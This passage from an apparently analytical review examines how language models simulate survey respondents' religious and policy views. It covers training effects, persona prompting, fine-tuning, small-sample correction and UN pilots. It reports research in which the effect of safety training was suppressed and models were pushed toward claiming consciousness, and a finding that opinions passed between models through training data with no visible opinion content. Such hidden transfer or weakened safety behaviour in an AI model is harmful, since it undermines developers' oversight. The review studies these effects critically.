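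Two standard sets of preference data changed these positions much less. Their preferred and rejected answers usually differed in style rather than in the position they took. Bhatia and colleagues call the resulting changes minimal, but this slightly understates them, since support for climate action rose by 27 points under one training method. Religion was not among the three topics they tabulated for this data.

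They then wrote new pairs of answers, one for and one against each topic, and trained Llama-3-3B to prefer one side. On religion, the effect depended on the training method. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of preferred answers relative to rejected ones, increased supportive replies by 43 points when the preferred answers favored religion and opposed replies by 38 points when they argued against it. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), which penalizes a model for moving far from its fine-tuned version, changed these figures by only 1 and 5 points.

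In Bhatia and colleagues' tests, PPO raised opposition to religion by 50 points in models fine-tuned on Alpaca. This contradicts their conclusion that PPO largely preserves what a model learned in fine-tuning. The paper reports identical changes for Llama and Qwen on every topic in that test, so at least one model's figures were probably copied by mistake.

Liu and colleagues tested what happens when training examples come from two groups in unequal numbers. They picked 104 questions on which most evangelical Protestants and most other Americans gave different answers. They rewrote half of these in many ways to make training examples, and varied the share of examples with the evangelical answer from 0% to 100%. Their agreement score is

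A = nₑ / (nₑ + nₒ)

where nₑ and nₒ are the numbers of questions on which the model gives the evangelical majority's answer and the other Americans' majority answer. If a model simply reflected its examples, A would equal the evangelical share. Instead, the models exaggerated whichever side was more common, by an average of 12 to 14 percentage points on the questions that the training covered. At that rate, a group that supplied 30% of the examples would supply about 18% of the model's answers. Reasoning before answering mostly removed the exaggeration. On the other half of the questions, the models leaned in the same direction but less strongly than their examples did.

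The preferences also spread between models. Liu and colleagues had the trained models answer ordinary tasks, including school math problems, and fine-tuned smaller models on those answers. The smaller models picked up some of their teachers' preferences, even though the examples contained no opinion questions. The transfer was strongest for the religious groups. A developer who searched the fine-tuning examples for religious content would find nothing to explain the smaller model's answers.

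These two studies show cause and effect because the researchers changed only the training. Fine-tuning and preference training can make a small model friendlier to religion or more hostile to it, and can make a minority's answers rarer than they were in the training examples. But the studies don't establish that this happened in any commercial model. Later training isn't always harmful. *Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models* (2025) found that a fine-tuned Gemma model matched the moral views of many countries well, while some large Llama models had correlations with those views near or below zero.

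### Three models with the effect of safety training suppressed

The most direct evidence on safety training comes from a July 2026 paper by Kim, Street and colleagues, *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs*. They tested Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, all small models far less capable than those of late 2026. They compared each ordinary model with two altered versions, one with the effect of safety training suppressed and one shifted toward claiming to be conscious. Neither change gave the model new information about religion, and none of the prompts included a persona.

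| Question | Ordinary models | Safety training suppressed | Shifted toward consciousness | People in the US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life after death (−1 to +1) | −0.73 | −0.07 | +0.53 | +0.61 |
| Belief in God (−1 to +1) | +0.03 | +0.33 | +0.52 | +0.58 |
| 13 supernatural items (0 to 3) | 1.20 | 1.63 | 2.11 | not given |
| Minds of animals (0 to 10) | 4.04 | 5.59 | 7.54 | 6.25 |
| Minds of chatbots (0 to 10) | 2.41 | 4.39 | 6.95 | 2.57 |
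| Minds of natural objects (0 to 10) | 2.26 | 4.33 | 6.99 | 2.36 |
| Minds of machines (0 to 10) | 1.88 | 3.66 | 6.82 | 1.86 |

The change is very large on the question of whether there is life after death. Because this question has only two answers, we can convert the scores into percentages. The ordinary models put about 14% of their probability on "yes", the models with safety training suppressed put 47%, and the shifted models put 77%. Among Americans, 81% answer "yes".

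The results are less consistent on a separate question about God. The average score rose from 4.58 in the ordinary models to 4.81 with safety training suppressed and 5.01 in the shifted models, but Gemma-2-2B scored 5.00 in all three versions. The paper also describes the question in two incompatible ways, once with six possible answers and once with four, so it is hard to know what the overall rise of 0.43 means.

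Kim and colleagues then compared the models with Americans on 95 questions from the General Social Survey, 42 of them about religion. They measured the gap between the human and model answers using Kullback–Leibler divergence. The gap fell by 0.31 when they suppressed safety training and by 0.83 when they shifted the models toward claiming consciousness. On the religion questions alone, it fell by 0.22 and 0.83.

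In the paper's results, suppressing safety training did slightly better than the consciousness shift on values (1.48 against 1.42), although the text says the shift brought the larger improvement on every subject. The evidence on values is thin, because it comes from five questions, four of which are about making sacrifices for a loved one.

### Whether the altered models answer like people

The ratings of minds cast doubt on Kim and colleagues' description of these changes as restoring human beliefs. The ordinary models were within 0.2 points of people on chatbots, natural objects and machines, and were far off only on animals. The shifted models were closer on animals but more than four points too high on everything else. They rated every category at about 7, whereas people think a cheetah has much more of a mind than a television.

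Answers to the supernatural questions follow the same pattern. On a scale where 2 means "probably does exist", the ordinary models' average belief ranged from 0.84 for vampires to 1.82 for hypnotism. The shifted models' 13 averages all fell between 2.05 and 2.16, so these models rated karma, ghosts, werewolves and the Loch Ness monster about equally likely to exist. The paper has no human answers to these questions, but a real population probably wouldn't believe in vampires as readily as in karma.

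These results look more like a general tendency to answer yes than a recovery of human beliefs. That tendency would also bring a model close to Americans on life after death, because most Americans answer yes. Reverse-worded questions could test this explanation. The 95 items include some, such as whether life serves no purpose, but the paper mostly reports averages for whole topics.

Two features of the method may also have widened the gap between the ordinary models and people. First, the example prompt for the General Social Survey questions included an instruction that models could pick a neutral option if they had reservations about answering. Interviewers don't normally say this, and it may have drawn cautious models toward the middle on questions like the one about God. Second, Kullback–Leibler divergence penalizes false certainty so heavily that a model can improve its score just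 by spreading its probability more evenly across the answers.

The human reference is also American. On life after death, the ordinary models' 14% is below the figures Evans and colleagues found in India (43%) and Sweden (38%), but the shifted models' 77% is further from both. The shifted models are much closer to the median of 64% across 35 countries. The two surveys are worded differently, so these comparisons are rough.

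### What caused the change

The experiment shows that altering these models' internal workings changed their answers about religion. It is weaker evidence that safety training made them secular. Suppressing the effect of safety training isn't the same as never applying it, because the alteration might also make the model more agreeable. A better test would compare two copies of a model, one trained with safety examples and one without.

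The role of consciousness is even more speculative. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tested whether denying consciousness causes the loss of belief. When they compared the internals of the base and later versions of Llama-3-8B, they found that attributing minds to nonhuman things was more closely associated with unsafe answers in the later version. They didn't make the same comparison for God or the afterlife.

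A simpler explanation is that the shifted models may have been playing the part of a person. Geoff Keeling, one of the researchers, told Live Science (*Google scientists removed a critical 'consciousness safeguard' from AI models*) that it is "kind of unsurprising" to get human-like answers from a model coaxed into a human's point of view. If that is what happened, a persona prompt might have a similar effect without altering the model. Nell Watson, an AI researcher who was not involved, told Live Science that larger commercial models may behave differently, though she thought the principle applied widely.

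Other researchers may be missing some effects of safety training because they avoid the questions most likely to reveal them. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) used the World Values Survey question on how important God is in people's lives instead of two alternatives, partly because the alternatives were more likely to make models refuse.

These findings don't establish whether suppressing safety training would produce better synthetic respondents. A model whose default answer to the afterlife question is 77% yes may still be unable to distinguish Sri Lankan Buddhists' views on reincarnation from those of Sri Lankan Muslims. Simulation also requires keeping track of what other people think, and the shifted models' accuracy on one test of this fell from about 41% to 34%. Two other checks of social reasoning and memory for the same stories showed no significant change.

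Researchers could settle this question by giving the same personas to all three versions of each model. If safety training hides beliefs that a model has learned people hold, suppressing that training should improve accuracy most when the faithful answer is one developers discourage, such as saying that curses work. It should make little difference on a subject like pensions. The closest existing test compared ordinary and less restricted versions of Llama and Mistral on the World Values Survey. The less restricted version was more accurate for Llama but less accurate for Mistral.

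## Attempts to improve the match

Researchers using a finished model can change the prompt, train the model further on survey answers, or adjust its results afterward, but they can't change its original training text. The three remedies need different kinds and amounts of human data, so they aren't equally useful for a population nobody has surveyed.

### Naming a country or using its language

The simplest remedies need no survey answers at all. In an early test of language, AlKhamissi, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, paired 303 Egyptians with 303 Americans of the same sex, age, social class, education and marital status. Four models answered 30 World Values Survey questions as each person, in English and in Arabic. The researchers gave partial credit for near misses and left out every question on which the two members of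 a pair had given the same answer. The scores, out of 100, were:

| Model | Egyptians, in English | Egyptians, in Arabic | Americans, in English | Americans, in Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 47.1 | 50.2 | 66.0 | 63.8 |
| AceGPT-Chat | 46.2 | 49.5 | 54.6 | 51.1 |
| Llama-2-Chat | 48.0 | 44.7 | 63.9 | 62.3 |
| mT0-XXL | 45.2 | 46.7 | 53.2 | 57.8 |

Prompting GPT-3.5 in Arabic brought its answers three points closer to those of Egyptians, but it still matched Americans much better. Its answers improved on questions about social values, political interest and security, but not on those about religious values. Llama-2-Chat did worse in Arabic, probably because it was trained mostly on English. AceGPT, the same model with further training on Arabic and English text, matched Egyptians better than Llama-2-Chat did in Arabic but scored about nine points lower than it on Americans in English.

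AlKhamissi and colleagues also tried "anthropological prompting", which tells the model to reason like an ethnographer about the persona's background and experiences before it answers. This raised GPT-3.5's score on Egyptians from 48.3 to 51.0 in English, about as much as switching to Arabic did.

More recent models benefit even less from language alone. Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, put 101 World Values Survey questions to four models for 13 combinations of language and country. They measured how far each prompt moved the model's answers toward the human ones, on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with its answers to a plain English question. Negative numbers mean that the answers moved away:

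| Model | Local language only | "The user is from this country" | "Answer as a person from this country" | "Predict how a person from this country would answer" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.034 | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

Prompting in local languages had helped somewhat in the Asian tests of smaller models, but here it slightly worsened the match for three of the four models. Asking for a prediction worked better than asking for role play in every model except Claude, possibly because a model playing a Jordanian still mixes in some of its default answers. This change only requires rewording the prompt, and persona prompts may have understated how well some models can predict people's answers.

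The gains are modest, however. GPT-5.4's best prompt reduced its distance from the human answers by about a fifth, from 0.343 to 0.270. Some of the remaining distance is unavoidable, because the model gave one answer for each country. If 60% of people say yes and 40% say no, answering yes still leaves a distance of 0.40. Gemini's figure leaves out the 21% of questions on which it hedged or refused.

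Country prompts helped most consistently on topics such as religion, while trust in institutions and views on democracy remained difficult. The match usually improved most for Jordan, where the default answers started far from the population's. Luther and Brown (2025), in *The American Ghost in the Machine*, likewise found that naming a country moved seven of eight models closer to its culture. But the models had trouble with Japan and China, even though two of the eight came from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

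A researcher could use these prompts for a population that nobody has surveyed, but there would be no human answers to check the results against, and the prompts can only draw out what the model has already learned. Much has been written about Egypt, India and China, which were also among the most improved, but a prompt that names a little-known religious minority might produce only a stereotype of its religion.

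### Personas built from people's values

Demographic personas don't specify people's values, so the model has to infer them. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues, 2026) puts the values in the prompt, using the Inglehart–Welzel cultural map. The map places people along two dimensions, one from traditional to secular values and the other from survival to self-expression values.

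Abels and colleagues first had Gemma-4-31B answer the map's questions as a "typical human". Its answers fell in the zone called Catholic Europe, a group of countries with a shared history, so the model didn't necessarily answer like a practicing Catholic. The researchers attribute the position to a Western bias that models default to when the prompt gives little information, though they didn't test where this bias comes from. Tao and colleagues had found GPT-4o's answers close to Finland's on the same map. Naming a country in the prompt moved Gemma's answers only part of the way toward that country's. Simulated people from the same country also had much more similar values than real people there do.

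To simulate Moldova with value personas, the researchers drew respondents from its World Values Survey sample and took their answers to the ten questions behind the map. Another language model turned each answer into a sentence beginning with "You", and the sentences for one respondent formed a persona. The main model then answered a new question as each persona, and the researchers averaged the probabilities it gave to each option across the personas.

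The researchers told the model that wrote the sentences to word them in a way that discouraged wider inferences, so that opposition to homosexuality, for instance, would not make a persona conservative on every subject. Without this instruction, the predictions were less accurate. Giving the main model the raw survey answers instead of sentences also worked less well.

Abels and colleagues tested 12 models, including GPT-5.4, on 35 other questions in ten countries and territories. Value personas predicted average answers better than country prompts or demographic personas in most combinations of model and country. The largest improvements were in places that models usually predict badly, such as Ghana. Adding nationality to a value persona made little difference. A persona's answers about material and postmaterial priorities improved predictions for Japan and Sweden but worsened them for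 Colombia and Puerto Rico.

The method had an easier task on religion than these results suggest. Four of the 35 test questions concern religion, and one of them asks how important religion is in the respondent's life. The persona already contains most of that answer, because one of the ten questions behind the map asks how important God is to the respondent. The researchers didn't test whether the method helps predict belief in reincarnation or curses, which would be harder.

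The simulated answers were still less varied than people's. Raising the temperature spreads answers out, but it also pulls the average toward the middle of the scale. Abels and colleagues therefore added a second adjustment that keeps the average fixed:

qₖ ∝ pₖ^(1/T) × exp(β rₖ)

Here pₖ is the model's original probability for option k, rₖ is the option's number and T is the temperature. The researchers choose β so that the new probabilities, qₖ, have the same average as the old ones. Suppose a model gives four ordered options 5%, 80%, 10% and 5%, for an average of 2.15. A temperature of 2 alone would raise the average to 2.33. With the adjustment, the probabilities become about 18%, 57%, 16% and 9%, which keeps the average at 2.15 but doubles the variance.

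Adjusting the temperature made the spread of the model's answers much closer to that of human answers, including on questions the researchers had not used to choose the temperature. But the adjustment doesn't change the averages, so it can't help when the model gets a group's average wrong.

Value personas currently require local people's answers to the ten questions, so they wouldn't work for an unsurveyed population. They could be useful where a survey covered those questions but not the one of interest. Performance leveled off after relatively few personas, so a small survey might be enough. A researcher could also use answers from a neighboring country, but this would assume that the two populations have similar values.

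### Fine-tuning on survey answers

Researchers can train a model on survey results instead of describing respondents in the prompt. Cao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations*, fine-tuned seven open-weight models of 7 to 32 billion parameters. Each training example contained a question, a country and the share of that country's respondents who chose each option. The researchers trained the models to match the whole answer distribution by reducing the Kullback–Leibler divergence between those shares and each model's probabilities.

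One study trained models on 150 World Values Survey questions in 46 countries, then tested them on new countries, new questions, and both at once. It scored similarity as 1 minus the Jensen-Shannon divergence. For the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3-8B, average similarity rose from 0.613 to 0.823. Similarity reached 0.88 to 0.89 for new countries on questions used in training, but only about 0.78 on new questions, where the model did no better for countries it had trained on than for other countries.

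A new country was a much smaller obstacle than a new question, which seems encouraging for unsurveyed populations, but the models had mostly learned how people around the world tend to answer each question. When the prompt named the wrong country, the fine-tuned Llama still scored 0.786, so about four-fifths of its improvement didn't depend on naming the right one. In the other six models, the proportion ranged from about half to 90%. Correct country labels added less than 0.03 on average in the paper's results, although its text gives the difference as 16.7%.

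Learning the usual answer to a question helps when countries answer it in fairly similar ways, but it would help much less with belief in reincarnation, which is far more common in Kenya than in Turkey. Cao and colleagues set aside the 35 questions on religious and ethical values to check their models during development (validation), so their test results don't cover religion. The fine-tuned models' answers also varied less between countries than people's answers did.

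*Can Persona-Prompted LLMs Emulate Subgroup Values?* tested fine-tuning within a single country. The Singapore study used the answers of 2,012 Singaporeans to 214 World Values Survey questions and divided them into 98 overlapping subgroups by age, sex, ethnicity and religion, alone or in pairs. Each subgroup's modal answer was the target. To find out which subjects divide Singaporeans, the researchers calculated a modal diversity score for each question:

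score = −Σ p(m) log₂ p(m) / log₂(min(S, C))

Here p(m) is the share of subgroups whose modal answer is m, S is the number of subgroups and C is the number of options. If the modal answers of four subgroups split evenly between two of four options, the score is 0.5. If all four have the same modal answer, it is 0. Religious values had the highest average score of any subject, at 0.318, compared with 0.109 for ethical values and 0.084 for trust and membership in organizations. A single Singaporean persona would therefore misrepresent more people on religion than on most other subjects.

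In one study, researchers fine-tuned seven open-weight models with up to about 8 billion parameters on 50 subgroups, such as Buddhists or Chinese women. They then tested the models on 48 combinations they hadn't trained on, such as Chinese Buddhists. Average accuracy in predicting a group's most common answer rose from 45.0% to 62.4%. Sailor2-8B, a model made for Southeast Asia, rose from 35.6% to 72.0%. GPT-4.1, the most accurate of the four OpenAI models in the study, scored 57.4% without fine-tuning.

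Only the labels for these combinations were new to the models. Nearly all Buddhists in Singapore are Chinese, so training on Buddhists' answers was almost the same as training on Chinese Buddhists' answers. The test also reused the training questions, and all the subgroups agreed on 49 of the 214. The gain shows that a small model can learn a country's survey results and combine them sensibly, but not that it could predict the answers of a group whose members nobody had interviewed.

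Fine-tuning improved the predictions for every group with a published breakdown, but some groups benefited more than others. The next table gives averages for the seven small models. The error is the distance between the predicted and actual modal answers, as a share of the scale:

| Subgroup | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese Protestants | 49.4% | 67.0% | 0.242 | 0.144 |
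| Chinese with no religion | 48.6% | 66.2% | 0.243 | 0.152 |
| Chinese Buddhists | 44.4% | 62.1% | 0.276 | 0.173 |
| Malay Muslims | 44.0% | 62.5% | 0.283 | 0.178 |
| Indian Hindus | 44.3% | 66.9% | 0.285 | 0.155 |

The researchers found that fine-tuning narrowed the gaps between subgroups in accuracy but widened the gaps in error. They measured the gap as the difference between the largest and smallest errors, divided by the largest. Across all kinds of subgroup, it rose from 0.280 to 0.336. Among the groups in the table, the gap widened only in relative terms, since the difference itself fell from 0.043 to 0.034 but rose from 15% to 19% of the largest error. Fine-tuning improved predictions for Malay Muslims, but it improved them proportionally more for Chinese Protestants, whom the models already predicted best.

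Fine-tuning also reduced refusals on subjects such as homosexuality and domestic violence, where some models had refused to answer up to 6.7% of the time. The improvement barely carried over to answers in the models' own words. When another model compared these answers with GPT-4.1's, fine-tuning raised the models' overall win rate by only 1.1 percentage points.

### What a modal answer leaves out

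The modal answer records only which option was most common. Thais and Indonesians have the same modal answer on belief in God, so a model trained on modal answers would learn that the two countries are the same on this question, and its training data would leave out the 40% of Thais who don't say they believe. Modal answers can also exaggerate small differences. If 51% of one group and 49% of another say yes, their modal answers differ even though the groups are nearly the same.

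Training on individuals' answers doesn't necessarily solve this. In *Aligned but Flattened*, Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026) fine-tuned six models of 4 to 9 billion parameters on the World Values Survey answers of 20 people from each of 14 countries. The models' answers became more accurate, by up to 11.9 points out of 100, but also much more alike across countries. The average difference between the answers of real people from different countries was 37.9. For the models' personas, it was between 17.5 and 31.2 before fine-tuning and below 11 for every model afterward. In one version of Gemma-2, it fell to 0.5, while accuracy rose by about two points.

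One example was a question about how often people attend religious services. Real respondents used all seven options, and 39% chose the most common one. The fine-tuned models chose that option far too often, except for one version of Qwen3, which favored an option that only 6% of people had chosen.

The accuracy measure in this study partly explains the result. It gives partial credit for near misses, so if a model can't distinguish two respondents, the safest prediction for both is an answer near the middle of the group. When the answer options have no order, the safest prediction is the most common answer. The fine-tuned models' predictions shifted toward these two kinds of answer. Training on whole distributions, as Cao and colleagues did, avoids rewarding a single safe prediction, but it requires enough respondents to measure each group's distribution.

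### Correction from a small pilot survey

Researchers can also correct a model's estimate with a few interviews, without changing the model. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) presents a general way to combine many machine predictions with a small set of real measurements. Researchers measure the model's error on the people interviewed and subtract it from the estimate for everyone else.

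Suppose a researcher wants to know what share of a population believes that curses can harm others. A model given the traits of 10,000 people predicts that 70% of them would say yes. She then interviews 100 other people chosen at random from the same population, and 50 say yes. Given the traits of those 100, the model predicts that 68 would. The model's figure for this sample is 18 points too high, so the corrected estimate is 70 − 18 = 52%.

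The correction removes the model's overall bias, but it doesn't always give a more precise answer than the interviews alone. The margin of error, at 95% confidence, is

1.96 × √(variance of the model's errors / 100 + variance of its predictions / 10,000)

The 100 interviews alone would give an estimate of 50%, plus or minus 9.8 points. If the model was wrong about 18 of the people interviewed, all of them unbelievers misclassified as believers, the corrected estimate has a margin of 7.6 points, about what 167 interviews alone would give. But if it was wrong about 38 people, 28 in one direction and 10 in the other, the margin is 11.6 points, and the researcher would have done better to use only the interviews.

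On an evenly divided yes-or-no question, a model with no overall bias has to be right about more than 75% of individuals to improve on the interviews. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were 71% accurate on World Values Survey questions, which would not have been enough, although those questions weren't all evenly divided.

*PPI++* (2023) deals with this problem by giving the model's predictions a weight, λ:

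estimate = human average + λ × (model's average for everyone − model's average for those interviewed)

Setting λ = 1 gives the original method, and setting λ = 0 leaves the model out. In the example with 38 errors, the best weight is about 0.28, which gives 50 + 0.28 × (70 − 68) = 50.6%, plus or minus 9.5 points. The model now adds about as much precision as seven extra interviews would.

Real surveys have produced similar gains. *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (Krsteski, Russo and colleagues, 2025) tested the weighted method on GPT-4o mini and three smaller models, using 100 human answers to American questions about diet, living standards and the Supreme Court. Before correction, the simulation methods had average errors of 35% to 86% of the true figure, compared with 3% to 5% afterward. However, most of that accuracy came from the 100 people. Adding the simulations to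 their answers improved precision by as much as one to seven extra interviews would have on average, and 14 at best.

Human answers used for fine-tuning can't also be used for correction, because a model's errors on people it was trained on reveal little about its errors on anyone else. With 1,000 human answers to a diet question, Krsteski and colleagues got the lowest bias by using 200 for fine-tuning and 800 for correction. Correcting the national average reduced the error for six of the seven subgroups they listed but raised it for women from 4.6% to 7.3%.

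*Beyond the Mean* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared prompting, fine-tuning and correction on a May 2020 survey of 1,466 South Koreans. Respondents rated the accuracy of 36 claims about COVID-19, half of them false. As with curses, a faithful synthetic respondent must sometimes accept claims that developers train models to reject. The researchers used 74 respondents as a pilot and tried to simulate the other 1,392.

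They looked at how well each respondent distinguished true claims from false ones, and measured fidelity in three ways. The first was whether traits such as age and trust in intuition had the same relationship to this ability as among real people. The others were the distance between the simulated and human distributions, and the correlation between each simulated respondent and the real one:

| Method | Pilot respondents used | Relationships (1 is best) | Distance (0 is best) | Individual correlation |
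|---|---|---|---|---|
| All claims in one prompt | 0 | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.12 |
| One claim per prompt | 0 | 0.80 | 0.48 | 0.31 |
| All claims in one prompt, with examples | 5 | 0.51 | 0.23 | 0.18 |
| One claim per prompt, with examples | 5 | 0.61 | 0.41 | 0.27 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 74 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.17 |
| Fine-tuning with a classifier | 74 | 0.85 | 0.17 | 0.37 |

The best method fine-tuned Qwen3-8B and added a small classifier that chose among the answer options directly, instead of having the model write its answer as text. Its clearest advantage was in matching the distribution of answers. On the other two measures, it did only slightly better than asking about one claim at a time, which needed no human answers. Even the best correlation, 0.37, accounts for only about 14% of the variation between individuals. Ordinary fine-tuning on data from the same 74 people did worse than the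 one-claim prompts on all three measures, so pilot data does not guarantee improvement. The ranking is uncertain because each result comes from a single pilot sample and a single training run.

The correction applied only to averages. People rated the false claims 2.04 on a four-point scale, while the model that saw all the claims at once rated them 1.77. The correction raised this to 2.12, which is closer, but it also raised the three other prompting methods, which were already nearly right at 2.01 to 2.06, to 2.11 or 2.12. Since all four ended up with almost the same average, the corrected figures probably reflect the pilot's average more than the models' ratings.

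The best method also worked less well for some groups. Its score for relationships was 0.85 overall but 0.40 among the 215 conservatives, and the margin of error for conservatives included zero. A pilot of 74 people can't include many members of any minority. A pilot of 100 Sri Lankans would include only about ten Muslims. If a model gave every religious group there the national rate of belief in reincarnation, the correction would be close to zero, and the estimate for Muslims would stay far too high.

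Correction requires interviews with members of the population, so it can't work for one that nobody has surveyed. If the model is accurate enough, correction might still make a first survey cheaper by reducing the number of interviews needed, say from 1,000 to 100. But the people interviewed have to be a random sample of the population. Otherwise, any gaps in who was interviewed will carry over to the final estimate.

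## Synthetic respondents in policy research

A government that uses synthetic respondents needs to know whether their errors would change its decisions, which a fidelity score alone doesn't show. *Beyond WEIRD*, one of the few studies to address this outside the West, put policy questions to people in the United States, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, and then to synthetic versions of them.

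### Policy opinion in the Gulf and Egypt

The questions covered sustainability, financial literacy and women's participation in the labor force. The researchers surveyed people in each country and recorded their demographic traits and attitudes. They then had GPT-4 answer the same survey as synthetic participants with similar characteristics. The survey asked about attitudes to policies and tested several interventions meant to change people's reported behavior.

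*Beyond WEIRD* reports that the synthetic answers were on average reasonably similar to the human ones in the United States, Saudi Arabia and the Emirates, though the correlations tended to be weaker in the two Gulf states. In all three countries, the synthetic participants tended to be more progressive and more financially literate than the people they simulated, but this gap was smaller in the Gulf. Several of the researchers work for the consultancy Strategy&, which published its own summary, *Generative AI to augment behavioral research*. It reports that GPT-4 overestimated support for policies more in the United States and underestimated it more in the Gulf states.

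GPT-4's smaller lean on Gulf opinion may reflect two errors that partly canceled out: a general lean toward progressive answers and a stereotype of people in the Gulf as conservative. The weaker correlations fit this explanation but don't establish it. The smaller lean doesn't by itself mean that GPT-4 captured Gulf opinion better.

Whether such errors matter depends on the decision. Suppose 80%, 65% and 55% of Saudis support three proposals, and a synthetic sample gives figures of 70%, 55% and 45%. The two sets of figures are perfectly correlated, so a ministry could use the sample to identify the most popular proposal. But it would wrongly conclude that the third lacks majority support.

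The interventions were a harder test, and Strategy& reports that their effects differed between human and synthetic participants. American evidence is more encouraging. The economist Steve Bickley describes a study in which Ashokkumar and colleagues gave GPT-4 the materials from 70 American experiments with almost 120,000 participants, and its predictions correlated strongly with the real results. But those experiments were text-based and took place in the country most covered in models' training data, so they don't show that a Saudi ministry could use a model to predict which message will bring more women into work.

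Strategy& concluded that GPT could help gauge reactions to prospective policies, but that it was "premature" to use it for later stages of policy development or for testing interventions. Using GPT to gauge reactions seems reasonable for ranking proposals, but not for estimating how many people support them.

*Synthetic Policymaking* supports the same distinction. It compared human and synthetic views of existing and prospective policies in Saudi Arabia, the Emirates and Qatar, using GPT-4o, GPT-5, DeepSeek and other models. The synthetic participants closely matched people on whether they favored each policy and on how the policies ranked. GPT-4o consistently did better than the newer GPT-5. Models given only a generic description of the country still predicted policy support well, which suggests that they needed little information about individuals to rank policies. However, every model's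 answers varied less than people's, so a minister relying on them might miss a minority that strongly opposes a popular policy.

*Synthetic Participants in Behavioural Scientific Research*, a 2025 master's thesis at the London School of Economics, asked 300 Americans and 300 Egyptians whether they approved of 20 policies, such as enrolling households in green energy unless they opt out. GPT-4o-mini, Mistral Large 2 and Claude Sonnet 4 each simulated both samples with three amounts of personal detail. The models reproduced the overall pattern of approval, but they were less reliable on individual policies and poor at matching individual people's answers. The simulations were considerably less faithful for Egyptians than for Americans, and adding personal detail made little difference.

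The Egyptian sample came from an online panel. It had no income quotas, partly because reliable income data were missing and partly because low-income Egyptians were hard to recruit. The thesis therefore tested how well models simulate Egyptians who join online panels. Poorer Egyptians, whom a ministry might most want to simulate, were probably underrepresented in the human data too.

None of these studies focused on religious belief. They provide evidence about opinion in mostly Muslim countries, but little evidence about whether a model can accurately report what Egyptians think of curses or the afterlife.

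### Public cases outside the West

Few governments or aid organizations have said publicly that they use synthetic respondents outside the West, and the documented cases are tests or pilots. Organizations may be using them privately, since they have little reason to announce it.

The largest test is SimulacraBench, a competition that UNHCR (the UN refugee agency), UNICEF, the World Bank, the UN Behavioural Science Group and Stanford University launched in August 2026. MacLennan, Haupt and colleagues write in *Can AI help us hear communities more clearly and efficiently?* that it uses four UN survey programs covering tens of thousands of people in 15 countries. The organizers have never released the survey answers, so a model can't do well by memorizing published results. Teams submit code, which the organizers run on secure computers, and get back only a score. The scoring also rewards models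 whose confidence matches their accuracy, so about 70% of the answers a model gives a 70% chance of being right should be right.

The UN Innovation Network's *SimulacraBench Competition* is a better test than most in the field because it uses unpublished survey data, whereas published surveys may be in a model's training text. The organizers hope that successful models could estimate answers that people skipped, shorten interviews and help agencies try out programs before paying for them. The planners of a vaccination campaign, for instance, need to know whether a community distrusts the vaccine or simply can't get to a clinic. No results appear to be public yet. The competition aims to validate AI representations of "hard-to-reach populations", but its data only cover people the UN managed to survey, so a good score would be weaker evidence about people it could not reach at all.

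An earlier UN pilot simulated individuals instead of a sample. *Does the United Nations need agents?* (Albrecht, 2025) describes two personas that users can question: Amina, a refugee in Chad's Metche camp, and Abdalla, a commander in Sudan's Rapid Support Forces. Each draws on cultural and contextual information that other AI systems collected. Amina might help a new aid worker prepare for a visit, but one persona can't show what share of the camp wants to go home.

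Albrecht recommends that affected communities share control over such personas, including the power to approve or change what the personas say. This would be a real safeguard, but it also weakens the case for the persona, because an agency that can consult a community about Amina's answers can usually ask the community at least some of the questions directly.

GeoPoll, a company that sells human surveys, considers it neither ethical nor accurate to replace fieldwork with simulations when decisions about policy, investment or aid are at stake. The company has a commercial interest in this conclusion, but the academic evidence from Africa points the same way.

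The World Bank's main household survey program plans to use AI to transcribe and translate interviews, detect errors and interpret open-ended answers, but its plans do not include synthetic respondents. The February 2026 presentation *Enhancing Living Standards Surveys in LMICs using Large Language Models* (Wollburg, 2026) describes plans to deploy these tools in Bangladesh, Nepal, Kenya and Malawi. Surveys that the program supported informed 101 World Bank projects worth $24.8 billion between 2008 and 2024.

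### How many interviews a model saves

The most common argument for synthetic respondents is that they save money, and it is a serious one. Wollburg notes that survey budgets in poorer countries are shrinking while governments and lenders want more data, sooner and for smaller areas. To judge the argument, we need to know how many interviews a model can save.

*What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* offers a way to measure this. A model is worth r respondents if its estimates are as accurate, on average, as those from interviewing r people chosen at random:

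r = V / G

V is the variance of one person's answer and G is the model's squared error, both summed over the answer options and averaged over many questions. If a single question splits people 60 to 40, V is 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48. A model that predicts 70 to 30 is off by 0.10 on each option, so G is 0.10² + 0.10² = 0.02 and the model is worth 0.48 / 0.02 = 24 respondents.

The researchers tested sixteen models. The best was Claude Fable 5.2, one of the strongest public models of late 2026:

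| Source of the estimate | Questions | Worth in respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 961 from older surveys | 23 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Afrobarometer, Latinobarómetro and GlobalOpinionQA only | 13 to 17 |
| Another population's real answer | older surveys | 10 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 246 from a weekly American poll | 31 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, given half the survey's real results | the other half of that poll | about 50 |
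| The same question, asked a few weeks earlier | 44 from that poll | 286 |

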